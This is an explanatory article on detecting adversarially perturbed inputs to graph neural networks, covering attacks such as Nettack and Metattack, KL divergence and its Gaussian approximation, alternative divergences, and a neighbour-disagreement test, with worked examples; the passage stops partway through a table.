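# Detecting adversarially perturbed graph inputs with KL divergence and related measures

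## What is an adversarially perturbed graph, and what must a detector decide?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data made up of objects and the links between them, such as papers and their citations or customers and their payments. For each object, or node, it computes a representation from the node's own features and those of its neighbours, then uses that representation to make a prediction, most often of the node's class. An adversarially perturbed graph is one that somebody has deliberately altered, usually in only a few places, to make such a model err. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) give the example of fraudsters who fake links to several customers with high credit scores to evade a fraud-detection model.

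One way to detect such alterations is to compute a statistic of the graph, measure how far it is from its values on clean data, and flag the graph when the distance exceeds a threshold. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, is one choice of distance. Whether this method can work depends first on how an attack changes the graph.

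### How one edge changes a prediction

An attributed graph is a pair $G=(A,X)$. For $N$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $N\times N$ table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node; in a citation network, a row might record which words occur in a paper's abstract. The standard victim in the attack literature is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling. It links every node to itself, $\tilde A = A+I$, counts the resulting degrees $\tilde d_i$, and computes each layer as

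$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\big(\hat A H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\big),\qquad \hat A_{ij}=\frac{\tilde A_{ij}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}},\qquad H^{(0)}=X.$$

For each node, a layer computes a weighted sum of the node's own row and its neighbours' rows, multiplies it by learned weights $W$, and applies a simple nonlinearity $\sigma$. The last layer replaces $\sigma$ with the softmax, $p_c=e^{h_c}/\sum_k e^{h_k}$, which turns class scores into probabilities. With two layers, a prediction depends on nodes up to two steps away.

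Take three papers and count the biology words and the physics words in each abstract. Paper $u$ has (1, 1), paper $v$ has (1, 0) and paper $w$ has (0, 2). At first only $u$ and $v$ share an edge. With a single layer and $W$ equal to the identity, the scores of $u$ are ½(1, 1) + ½(1, 0) = (1, 0.5), and the softmax gives biology a probability of 0.62. Now add one edge between $u$ and $w$. The degree of $u$, self-link included, rises from 2 to 3, and its scores become

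$$\tfrac13(1,1)+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}(1,0)+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}(0,2)\approx(0.74,\;1.15).$$

Biology drops to 0.40 and the predicted class flips, although nobody touched the text of $u$.

Averaging over neighbours normally helps because many graphs show homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share labels or features. But it also lets an edge added by an attacker affect the prediction. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* that an attacker can even change a node's prediction without altering any of that node's own features or edges.

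### Kinds of attack

Attackers can add or delete edges, change features, or inject new nodes and connect them to existing ones. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) argues that the first two methods have limited practical use because they require permission to modify existing parts of the graph. The paper proposes an injection attack, so this argument favors its own method, but the point is fair for a social network, where opening a fake account is easier than editing somebody else's friendships.

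A targeted attack aims at one node or a small set of nodes. It is direct if the attacker edits the target itself, and an influencer attack if the attacker can edit only other nodes. A global attack aims to lower accuracy across the whole test set. All of these fit one formulation, which Jin and colleagues set out: find a graph $G'=(A',X')$ that minimises the attacker's loss

$$\mathcal L_{atk}\big(f_{\theta^*}(G')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|A'-A\|_0+\|X'-X\|_0\le\Delta,$$

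where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts changed entries and $\Delta$ is the budget. If the parameters $\theta^*$ come from training on the clean $G$, this is evasion: the model is fixed and only its input changes. If they come from training on $G'$, it is poisoning.

The difference between evasion and poisoning matters for detection because a defender facing evasion may still have the training graph as a clean reference, which poisoning may have contaminated. The two are also harder to separate on graphs, because node classification is usually transductive, meaning that the unlabelled test nodes and their features and edges are already present during training.

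### What Nettack and Metattack optimise

Nettack, which Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) introduced in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, is a targeted attack. For a target $v_0$ with current class $c_{old}$, it maximises

$$\max_{c\ne c_{old}}\ \ln Z_{v_0,c}-\ln Z_{v_0,c_{old}},$$

where $Z$ holds the predicted class probabilities. Retraining the victim after every trial edit would cost too much, so Nettack scores edits on a surrogate: a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity, whose class scores are simply $\hat A^2XW$. At each step it tries every allowed single change, keeps the one that raises the objective most, and repeats until the budget runs out. The allowed changes exclude those that would visibly shift the degree distribution, and a node may gain a feature only if that feature plausibly co-occurs with the ones it already has.

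In the main experiments, the budget was the target's degree plus two. On the citation network Cora-ML, a GCN retrained on the attacked graph classified 1% of the targets correctly, compared with 90% on the clean graph. When Nettack could edit only five of the target's neighbours, the GCN classified 67% correctly.

Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann, is a global poisoning attack that treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter of training. It trains a surrogate for 100 steps of gradient descent, then differentiates the attacker's loss through those steps to find how changing each possible edge would affect the trained model. It adds or removes the most damaging edge, retrains the surrogate and repeats. The attacker does not know the test labels, so the strongest variant uses the surrogate's predictions instead. With a budget of 5% of the edges, about 400 on Cora-ML, the attack raised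 a GCN's misclassification rate from 16.6% to 24.5% on that dataset and from 6.4% to 22.5% on a network of political blogs.

On Cora-ML, 71% of Metattack's changes were new edges between nodes of different classes. Such edges reduce homophily, which a detector can measure. But this pattern doesn't fully explain the attack's effect. A baseline with access to every true label, which randomly deleted edges within classes and inserted edges between them, reached a misclassification rate of only 18.0%.

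Zügner and Günnemann also found that the damage lies mostly in the trained weights. Cleanly trained weights lost little accuracy when applied to a graph with a quarter of its edges modified, but the poisoned weights had low accuracy even on the clean graph. A detector that inspects only inputs arriving after training could therefore find nothing wrong while the model misclassifies them.

### Which attacks are strongest now

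Both attacks remain standard test cases: *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) uses them as its representative pair. For a current ranking of targeted attacks, the best evidence comes from Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. They reran six published attacks and a cheap baseline over more than 453,000 training runs, with tuned victim models, five data splits and 50 target nodes per experiment. Besides Nettack, the attacks include:

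- FGA, which flips the edges with the largest gradients;
- PR-BCD, which optimises random blocks of the adjacency matrix so that it can handle large graphs;
- SGA, which searches only a small subgraph around the target.

The baseline, L¹D-RND, draws candidate nodes at random and favors well-connected ones when it adds an edge. The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified after an evasion attack changed one edge.

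| Graph | Nettack | FGA | PR-BCD | SGA | L¹D-RND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora (homophilous) | 29.6 | 27.9 | 32.1 | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| PubMed (homophilous) | 33.7 | 35.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 | 10.9 |
| Squirrel (heterophilous) | 1.9 | 62.4 | 69.9 | 52.0 | 24.9 |
| Chameleon (heterophilous) | 3.1 | 62.4 | 58.0 | 45.5 | 21.9 |
| OGB-arXiv (169,343 nodes) | not completed | not completed | 23.3 | 36.7 | 16.0 |

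With two to five changes, Nettack wins 36 of 48 evasion settings on homophilous graphs. On heterophilous graphs, where neighbours tend to differ, FGA ranks first on average and Nettack second to last, though results there vary widely between runs. On OGB-arXiv, only three methods finished within the 120-hour limit, and SGA won at every budget. The strongest attack therefore depends on the graph, and a detector tested only against Nettack on Cora has been tested against one attack, on a type of graph where that attack does well. The ranking also omits Metattack and node injection.

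*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) describes poisoning as more damaging than evasion, a common claim that the benchmark only partly supports. The claim mostly holds for undefended models. Nettack's one-edge success averaged 27.8% under evasion and 32.5% under poisoning on the homophilous graphs, although the order reversed slightly on PubMed. With defences, the order is unclear. Nettack's average was 32.2% under evasion and 23.6% under poisoning, but the one-edge averages over all attacks were mostly a little higher under poisoning.

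A node's degree affects whether an attack succeeds at least as much as the choice of attack does. In Ngo and colleagues' tests on Cora, the three leading attacks flipped the predictions for 88% of degree-1 nodes on average but only 6% of degree-14 nodes. Zügner and colleagues had found high-degree nodes only slightly harder to attack, probably because they allowed more changes for nodes with more neighbours. They permitted 102 changes for a node with 100 neighbours, while Ngo and colleagues allowed at most five. Flipping a well-connected node takes many edits, which leave more for a detector to find, but the most vulnerable nodes may need only one.

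### Detecting, hardening and repairing

Detection is one of several defences, and not the most common. Jin and colleagues list it alongside adversarial training (teaching the model on attacked examples), certification (proving that no perturbation within a budget can change a prediction), purification (cleaning the graph before or during training) and attention mechanisms that give suspicious edges less weight. All the defences Ngo and colleagues tested improve the graph, the training or the architecture. None of them indicates whether an attack took place, so their misclassification rates cannot be used as detection rates.

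Detection and repair are less distinct than the list suggests. One well-known purification method deletes every edge whose endpoints have too few features in common. Like a detector, it compares a score with a threshold, but it deletes the edges it flags without reporting them. A mistake therefore removes a genuine edge instead of raising a false alarm. On Chameleon, the defence GNNGuard pruned every edge in the graph, so the attacks had no effect, but the GNN had no edges left to use.

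### Detection as a hypothesis test

The null hypothesis $H_0$ is that the input comes from the clean distribution; the alternative $H_1$ is that somebody has perturbed it. A detector computes a score $T$ and raises an alarm when $T>\tau$. Two rates describe its performance:

$$\text{false-positive rate}=P(T>\tau\mid H_0),\qquad \text{recall}=P(T>\tau\mid H_1).$$

The false-positive rate, or type I error rate, is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. Recall is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and one minus recall is the type II error rate. $\tau$ is usually set to a high quantile of the scores on a clean reference set. The 95th percentile gives a false-positive rate of about 5%, as long as new clean inputs resemble the reference set.

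Lowering $\tau$ raises both rates. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as $\tau$ varies, and the area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a random attacked input scores above a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose four clean graphs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two attacked graphs score 2.5 and 5. The attacked graph scores higher in six of the eight possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. With $\tau=4$ the detector catches one attack and raises no false alarms. To catch both, it needs a threshold below 2.5, which flags at least half of the clean graphs. An operator can't tell from the AUC which of these trade-offs is acceptable. On Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes, even a 5% false-positive rate per node means about 140 false alarms in one pass.

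We can estimate the distribution under $H_0$ from clean data, but the attacker chooses the distribution under $H_1$. An attacker who knows $T$ can try to keep its value small. Rejecting $H_0$ shows only that the input is unusual, and it may be a natural outlier rather than an attack.

### What to test, and what to compare

The hypotheses can concern a single node, an edge, a set of nodes or the whole graph. This choice determines how much data each test has and how much of the attack that data contains. A single node has one feature vector and perhaps a handful of neighbours, which is little data for estimating a distribution, but a targeted attack concentrates its effect there. A whole-graph statistic dilutes that effect by pooling thousands of nodes. On Cora-ML, one added edge is only one in about 8,000, whereas Metattack's budget is one edge in 20. Testing a set of nodes lies in between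 and allows a direct comparison of the distributions of a reference sample and a suspect sample. Testing individual edges points to the change that needs undoing, but requires many more tests.

A detector can compare predictions, features or hidden representations, and structure. In the three-paper example, the added edge affects each differently. The raw features of $u$ do not change, so a test on them returns the same score. The representation of $u$ moves from (1, 0.5) to (0.74, 1.15). Before the attack, $u$ and $v$ both had a biology probability of 0.62. Afterwards $v$ stays at 0.62, $u$ falls to 0.40, and the new neighbour $w$ is at 0.27, so the prediction for $u$ now differs from those of its neighbours. Two degrees go up by one, which is unremarkable in a large graph. A feature attack would change the raw features and leave every degree the same. An injected node adds a new row to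 both matrices and has no earlier record, so a detector can compare it only with other nodes.

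## What does KL divergence measure, and what does a Gaussian approximation change?

Take two distributions over the same finite set of outcomes, such as the classes a GNN can predict or the bins of a degree histogram. The KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

where outcomes with $p_k=0$ contribute nothing. In a detector, $p$ usually describes the suspect input and $q$ the clean reference. Each ratio $p_k/q_k$ compares how often the outcome occurs in the two, and the divergence averages the logarithms of these ratios, weighted by $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are equal. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For continuous data, densities replace probabilities and an integral replaces the sum:

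$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

In the three-paper example, the added edge changed the class probabilities of paper $u$ from (0.62, 0.38) to (0.40, 0.60). The KL divergence of the new prediction from the old one is 0.40 ln(0.40/0.62) + 0.60 ln(0.60/0.38), or about 0.10 nats.

### Direction, zeros and the usual remedies

Swapping the two predictions for $u$ also gives about 0.10 because they are close together. Order matters more for an even split (0.5, 0.5) and a confident prediction (0.99, 0.01). The divergence is 1.61 nats with the even split first and 0.64 with the confident prediction first, because the second outcome has the large log-ratio and its weight falls from one half to one hundredth. Putting the suspect distribution first therefore gives high scores to inputs full of things that are rare in clean data, while putting the clean distribution first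 gives high scores to inputs that lack common things.

The direction of the KL divergence can affect how well it detects attacks. *When Not to Classify* (2017) used it to compare two estimates of an image's class probabilities, one from the classifier's output and one from densities fitted to the classifier's hidden layers. The paper's chosen direction detected attacks better than the reverse, and modestly better than a symmetric version.

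If $q_k=0$ for an outcome with $p_k>0$, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, apart from rounding, so this rarely happens when comparing predictions. It happens more easily with histograms, which can have empty bins. Suppose 100 clean nodes fall into three degree bins as 60, 40 and 0, and 100 suspect nodes as 50, 40 and 10. With $p$ as the suspect distribution and $q$ as the clean one, the empty third bin makes the divergence infinite, even though the histograms differ by only ten nodes.

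Smoothing avoids this by adding a small constant to every count in the reference. Adding 1 gives a divergence of 0.15 nats, but adding 0.01 gives 0.60, so a detection threshold chosen with one constant is not valid for another.

A symmetrised KL, also called the Jeffreys divergence, adds the two directions: $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022) uses it for graph purification, scoring each edge by the symmetrised divergence between the predictions at its two ends. This settles the question of direction but can still be infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence solves both problems by comparing each distribution with their average:

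$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

Since $m$ is positive wherever either distribution is, no denominator can be zero. On the unsmoothed degree bins, the result is 0.037 nats. *A family of statistical symmetric divergences based on Jensen's inequality* (2010) also notes that the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a metric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality.

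The Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.693, once two distributions have no outcomes in common, so moving them further apart cannot raise it (*On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, 2019). It also has no closed formula for two Gaussians, because their average is a mixture and not a Gaussian. Nielsen (2019), in *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances*, avoids this problem by replacing the ordinary average with a geometric one, which changes the measure. In *Detecting Regions of Maximal Divergence for Spatio-Temporal Anomaly Detection* (2018), KL clearly outperformed Jensen–Shannon when the detector used a Gaussian model, probably because Jensen–Shannon lacks a closed formula.

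### The link to the likelihood ratio

Suppose a defender knew both the distribution $p$ of attacked data and the distribution $q$ of clean data. The log-likelihood ratio $\Lambda(x)=\ln\big(p(x)/q(x)\big)$ would then measure how strongly an observation $x$ supports the hypothesis of an attack. Its average over attacked data is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is therefore the expected evidence for an attack per observation. Its average over clean data is $-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, where the negative sign means evidence against an attack.

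This ratio matters because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that raises an alarm when $\Lambda(x)$ exceeds a constant has the lowest miss rate possible for its false-positive rate (Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2026, *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations*).

Suppose clean data follow the normal distribution $N(0,1)$ and an attack moves the mean to 0.5. The log-likelihood ratio is then $\Lambda(x)=0.5x-0.125$, which averages 0.125 on attacked data and −0.125 on clean data. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best test flags every $x$ above 1.645 and catches only 12.6% of attacked observations. With 50 independent observations, the best test uses their mean and catches 97% of attacks at the same false-positive rate. An attack on many nodes can therefore be detectable even when the divergence per node is small.

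Stein's lemma describes this improvement for large samples. With the false-positive rate fixed, the miss rate of the best test on $n$ independent observations shrinks roughly like $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}$, where $q$ is the clean distribution and $p$ is the attacked one. A miss requires attacked data to look like typical clean data, which is why this divergence averages the log-likelihood ratio over the clean distribution. If the recall is fixed instead, the false-positive rate shrinks roughly like $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}$. Aksoy and colleagues print the first result with the distributions in the opposite order, but this makes no difference in their Gaussian example, where both directions equal 0.5 nats.

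A detector that has only clean data can't run the Neyman–Pearson test. *Relative Entropy and Statistics* (2008) gives a form of the test that makes the gap plain. If $f$ is the observed distribution of a sample, the optimal test raises an alarm when

$$\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,q)-\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,p)\ge\tau.$$

A detector with only a clean reference can compute the first term but not the second, so it measures how far the sample is from clean data without checking whether the sample is any closer to attacked data. In the example above, a defender who doesn't know which way the mean will move has to flag values in both tails, beyond ±1.96. This keeps the false-positive rate at 5% but lowers recall from 12.6% to 7.9%.

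Even if a defender has a model of the attack, the guarantee holds only if that model is right. *Statistical divergences in high-dimensional hypothesis testing* (2024) stresses that the proof assumes one of the two hypotheses describes the data exactly. When neither does, no theorem makes KL the uniquely correct measure, and other divergences may work better.

### The formula for two Gaussians

To compute KL from its definition, a detector needs both distributions in full. Estimating a density over dozens of hidden features from a few thousand nodes is difficult. A Gaussian approximation replaces each distribution with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance, leaving only those two quantities to estimate. In one dimension, for a suspect mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ against clean values $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$,

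$$\mathrm{KL}=\underbrace{\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}}_{\text{mean shift}}+\underbrace{\frac12\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}-1-\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}\Big)}_{\text{covariance}}.$$

The covariance term is zero when the two variances are equal and positive otherwise. The table compares four suspect distributions with a clean $N(0,1)$.

| Suspect distribution | Mean-shift term | Covariance term | KL, suspect first | KL, clean first |
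| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mean 0.5, deviation 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| mean 0, deviation 2 | 0 | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.318 |
| mean 0, deviation 0.5 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.807 |
| mean 0.5, deviation 2 | 0.125 | 0.807 | 0.932 | 0.349 |

When the suspect distribution is the first argument, doubling its spread gives a KL divergence of 0.807 nats, while halving it gives 0.318. A detector that uses this direction therefore responds more to attacks that scatter representations than to attacks that bunch them together.

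For $d$ features, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, give the general formula, which splits in the same way:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\underbrace{\tfrac12(\mu-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\mu-\mu_0)}_{\text{mean shift}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\Big(\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_0^{-1}\Sigma)-d-\ln\frac{|\Sigma|}{|\Sigma_0|}\Big)}_{\text{covariance}}.$$

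Here $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the suspect and clean covariance matrices, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $|\cdot|$ is the determinant. They also prove a limit on how large the divergence can be in one direction when it is small in the other, whatever the number of dimensions. If it is 0.01 nats in one direction, it is at most about 0.0115 in the other. The choice of direction therefore matters little for barely perturbed inputs, but a lot for the large changes in the table.

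The covariance term also responds to changes in how features vary together. Suppose two clean features are independent with variance 1, and an attack gives them a correlation of 0.8 without changing their means or variances. The KL divergence computed separately for each feature would be zero, while the joint formula gives 0.51 nats.

The formula needs both covariance matrices to be invertible. A sample of $n$ nodes has a singular covariance matrix whenever $n\le d$, so a small group of suspect nodes makes the logarithm diverge. Pooling features or adding a small constant to the diagonal fixes this, but introduces another choice that affects the score. Even with many nodes, sampling error makes the estimate positive when nothing has changed.

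### Scoring a single point

One node has a feature vector but no covariance of its own, so the full formula cannot apply to it. If the two covariances are equal, however, the covariance term vanishes and what remains is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12 D^2,\qquad D^2=(\mu-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\mu-\mu_0).$$

$D$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a mean, scaled by the reference covariance. To score a single node with features $x$, a detector uses the clean covariance and substitutes $x$ for $\mu$, in effect treating $x$ as the mean of a shifted copy of the clean distribution. The score can also be justified without this shifted distribution, because the negative log-density of $x$ under the clean Gaussian is $\frac12D^2$ plus a constant, so a large distance means that the point would be rare among clean data.

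Suppose two clean features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean distance from the origin, but their squared Mahalanobis distances $D^2$ are 1.11 and 10. The second distance is larger because features with a strong positive correlation rarely take values of opposite sign this far from the mean. If the clean features are Gaussian, 95% of clean points have $D^2$ below 5.99, so a threshold at that value flags (1, −1) and passes (1, 1).

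Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this score to detecting adversarial images. They fitted one Gaussian per class to a network's hidden features, with a covariance matrix shared by all classes, and measured the distance to the nearest class mean. They argued for the Gaussian on the grounds that this model gives class probabilities of the softmax form. The converse doesn't hold, since a softmax classifier can work well on features that are far from Gaussian. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in several image models where the score performed badly, the features had much heavier tails than a Gaussian.

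### Two uses of a Gaussian that are easy to confuse

A detector can fit a Gaussian to the features, as above, so that KL or the Mahalanobis distance has a formula. It can also fit a Gaussian to its scores on clean data to set a threshold. A detector may rely on either assumption without the other.

Zhang, Khan and Coates (2019), in *Comparing and Detecting Adversarial Attacks for Graph Deep Learning*, fit a Gaussian only to the scores. Their neighbour-disagreement test scores a node by averaging KL divergences between predicted class probabilities. These distributions are discrete, so the score can be computed with the sum at the start of this section, without a Gaussian approximation. They then fit a normal distribution to the logarithms of the scores of unperturbed nodes and set the threshold at the value that leaves the desired false-positive rate in the upper tail. If the log-scores had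 mean −3 and standard deviation 1, the threshold for 5% would be −3 + 1.645 = −1.355, which corresponds to a score of 0.26. The paper cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma for this step. The procedure fixes the false-positive rate, as the lemma requires, but the lemma's optimality claim also needs the distribution of scores under attack, which the procedure doesn't use.

If the scores aren't normal, the threshold is in the wrong place and the false-positive rate differs from the one the operator asked for, but the order of the scores and the AUC don't change. Using an empirical quantile of clean scores as the threshold avoids this problem, given enough clean nodes. If the features aren't normal, the scores themselves may rank nodes badly, and moving the threshold won't fix that. The 5.99 threshold in the previous example depends on Gaussian features for both the score and its distribution.

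### What the mean and covariance leave out

A fair coin that lands on −1 or +1 has mean 0 and variance 1, the same as $N(0,1)$. The Gaussian approximation replaces the coin's distribution with $N(0,1)$, so it gives a KL divergence of zero. The exact divergence of the coin from $N(0,1)$ is infinite, because $N(0,1)$ gives zero probability to the exact values −1 and +1. If an attacker could change the distribution of features in this way, with the same mean and variance, the Gaussian formula would not reveal the change, however many nodes the detector examined.

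We can say exactly how much is missing when the clean distribution $q$ is itself Gaussian. Let $p$ be the suspect distribution and $\phi$ the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\phi)+\mathrm{KL}(\phi\,\|\,q).$$

This holds because the log-ratio of two Gaussians is a quadratic function of $x$, whose average depends only on the mean and covariance and is therefore the same under $p$ and $\phi$. The Gaussian formula gives the last term and drops $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\phi)$. *A New Estimator of Kullback-Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (Çadırcı and Singull, 2026) sets out the classical result that the dropped term equals the entropy of $\phi$ minus the entropy of $p$, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution's probability is. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so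 the dropped term is zero only if $p$ is also Gaussian. For a uniform distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the dropped term is 0.18 nats, which is more than the 0.125 nats from a mean shift of half a standard deviation.

When the clean data are not Gaussian, the approximation can also be far too large. For example, if a word occurs in 1% of clean abstracts and 2% of suspect ones, the exact KL divergence for this binary feature is 0.004 nats. Fitting Gaussians to the zeros and ones gives 0.15, nearly forty times as much, mostly because the variance almost doubles. A detector can still use this value as a score if it sets the threshold from clean data, but the value no longer measures evidence in nats.

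A badly fitting reference can also reverse the ranking. A GNN that separates two classes well might place clean nodes in tight clusters around −1 and +1. One Gaussian fitted to both clusters has its mean at 0, so a node pushed to 0, in the empty gap between them, gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the least suspicious score possible. Fitting a Gaussian to each class, as Lee and colleagues do, solves this problem. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.2, the same node is five standard deviations from either mean. But one Gaussian may not capture the structure within a class.

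### Measures that do not fix the shape

One alternative is to keep KL and drop the Gaussian. The nearest-neighbour estimator that Çadırcı and Singull describe works directly from two samples. For each of $N$ suspect points, it finds the distance $\rho_i$ to the $k$-th nearest other suspect point and the distance $\nu_i$ to the $k$-th nearest of $M$ clean points. For large samples the estimate is approximately

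$$\frac dN\sum_{i=1}^N\ln\frac{\nu_i}{\rho_i}+\ln\frac{M}{N-1}.$$

Where suspect points are dense and clean points are sparse, $\nu_i$ exceeds $\rho_i$ and the estimate rises. The method assumes continuous data, so it suits hidden representations better than raw binary features. With binary features, two papers can have identical word vectors, and the distance of zero between them can leave the logarithm undefined.

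Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples without estimating any density. It uses a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that scores how similar two points are, such as $\exp(-(x-y)^2/2h^2)$, where the bandwidth $h$ sets the scale. Its square is the average similarity within each distribution minus the similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(X,X')+\mathbb E\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(X,Y),$$

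with $X,X'$ drawn independently from one distribution and $Y,Y'$ from the other. Equivalently, MMD is the largest difference in average value that any function from a class determined by the kernel can have between the two distributions. With the Gaussian kernel above, it is zero only when they are equal. The name is unfortunate here: a Gaussian kernel is a way of measuring similarity and does not assume that the data are Gaussian.

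How well MMD detects a difference depends heavily on the kernel. For the coin and $N(0,1)$, the squared MMD is 0.044 with a bandwidth of 1 but less than 0.0000001 with a bandwidth of 10, which is too small to detect in any realistic sample. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that a standard Gaussian kernel failed to separate attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. A kernel that also used the hidden features of a trained classifier, with parameters tuned for detection, succeeded. For graphs, *Detection and Defense of Topological Adversarial Attacks on Graphs* (Zhang, Regol and colleagues, 2021) proposes a kernel test of whether somebody has corrupted a given subset of nodes. An MMD test of this kind needs a set of suspect nodes, since one node alone gives no estimate of the similarity within its distribution.

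The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W_1(p,q)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb E_{(X,Y)\sim\gamma}\,\|X-Y\|,$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing draws from $p$ with draws from $q$. In one dimension, the best pairing matches the smallest values with the smallest and so on upwards. The distance stays finite when the distributions have no values in common, and it keeps growing as they move apart, unlike Jensen–Shannon. But it is in the units of the features, so multiplying a feature by ten multiplies that feature's contribution, whereas rescaling leaves KL unchanged. Estimates from samples also become unreliable as the number of features grows.

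The measures respond quite differently to the same two changes to a clean $N(0,1)$. Each row has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Measure | Mean shifted by 0.5 | Fair coin on −1 and +1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL with Gaussian approximation | 0.125 | 0 |
| Exact KL, suspect first | 0.125 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.030 | 0.693 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel, $h=1$ | 0.047 | 0.044 |
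| Wasserstein, $W_1$ | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Under MMD and Wasserstein distance, the coin is about as far from the clean distribution as the shifted normal is. The version of Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances also has a closed form for Gaussians, but a detector that fits Gaussians to use that formula will again give the coin a score of zero.

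## Do a node's predictions disagree with its neighbours' after an attack?

In a graph with homophily, a GNN usually makes similar predictions for a node and its neighbours. An attacker who wants to change a node's predicted class usually connects it to nodes of another class, which leaves the node with neighbours whose predictions conflict. A neighbour-disagreement test measures this conflict and flags the node if it exceeds a threshold. The test compares predictions only within the suspect graph, so the defender needs some clean nodes to set the threshold but doesn't need an earlier copy of the node.

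Zhang and colleagues published such a test in 2019, and researchers have since reused it in other detectors or tried to outperform it. The test has one score for first-order proximity, the similarity of two linked nodes, and another for second-order proximity, the similarity of two nodes with a common neighbour. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from research on node embeddings, which separates these two kinds of proximity.

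### The two scores

Let $p_i$ be the softmax output for node $i$, $N(i)$ the set of its neighbours and $m$ their number. The scores are

$$\mathrm{prox}_1(i)=\frac1m\sum_{j\in N(i)}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p_j),\qquad \mathrm{prox}_2(i)=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\sum_{k\in N(i)}\mathrm{KL}(p_j\,\|\,p_k).$$

The first measure averages the divergence of the node's prediction from each neighbour's. The second leaves the node out and averages the divergence over pairs of its $m$ neighbours. The divergence of a neighbour's prediction from itself is zero, so only the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different neighbours contribute.

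Suppose a paper has two neighbours from its own field, both with predictions (0.9, 0.1). An attacker adds edges linking it to two papers from another field, both with predictions (0.1, 0.9), and its own prediction moves to (0.5, 0.5). Its divergence from each of the four neighbours is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51, so prox1 is 0.51. prox2 averages the divergence over the twelve ordered pairs of neighbours. Eight pairs cross from one field to the other, each with a divergence of 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) = 1.76. The other four have a divergence of 0, so prox2 is 8 × 1.76/12 = 1.17.

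The neighbour pairs give the higher score because a GCN averages over neighbours. An attacked node often ends up between the two groups, closer to each group than the groups are to each other. But the node's own prediction is sometimes more informative, as the table shows for five neighbourhoods.

| Neighbourhood | prox1 | prox2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Node at (0.9, 0.1), four neighbours also at (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0 |
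| Node at (0.5, 0.5), two neighbours on each side | 0.51 | 1.17 |
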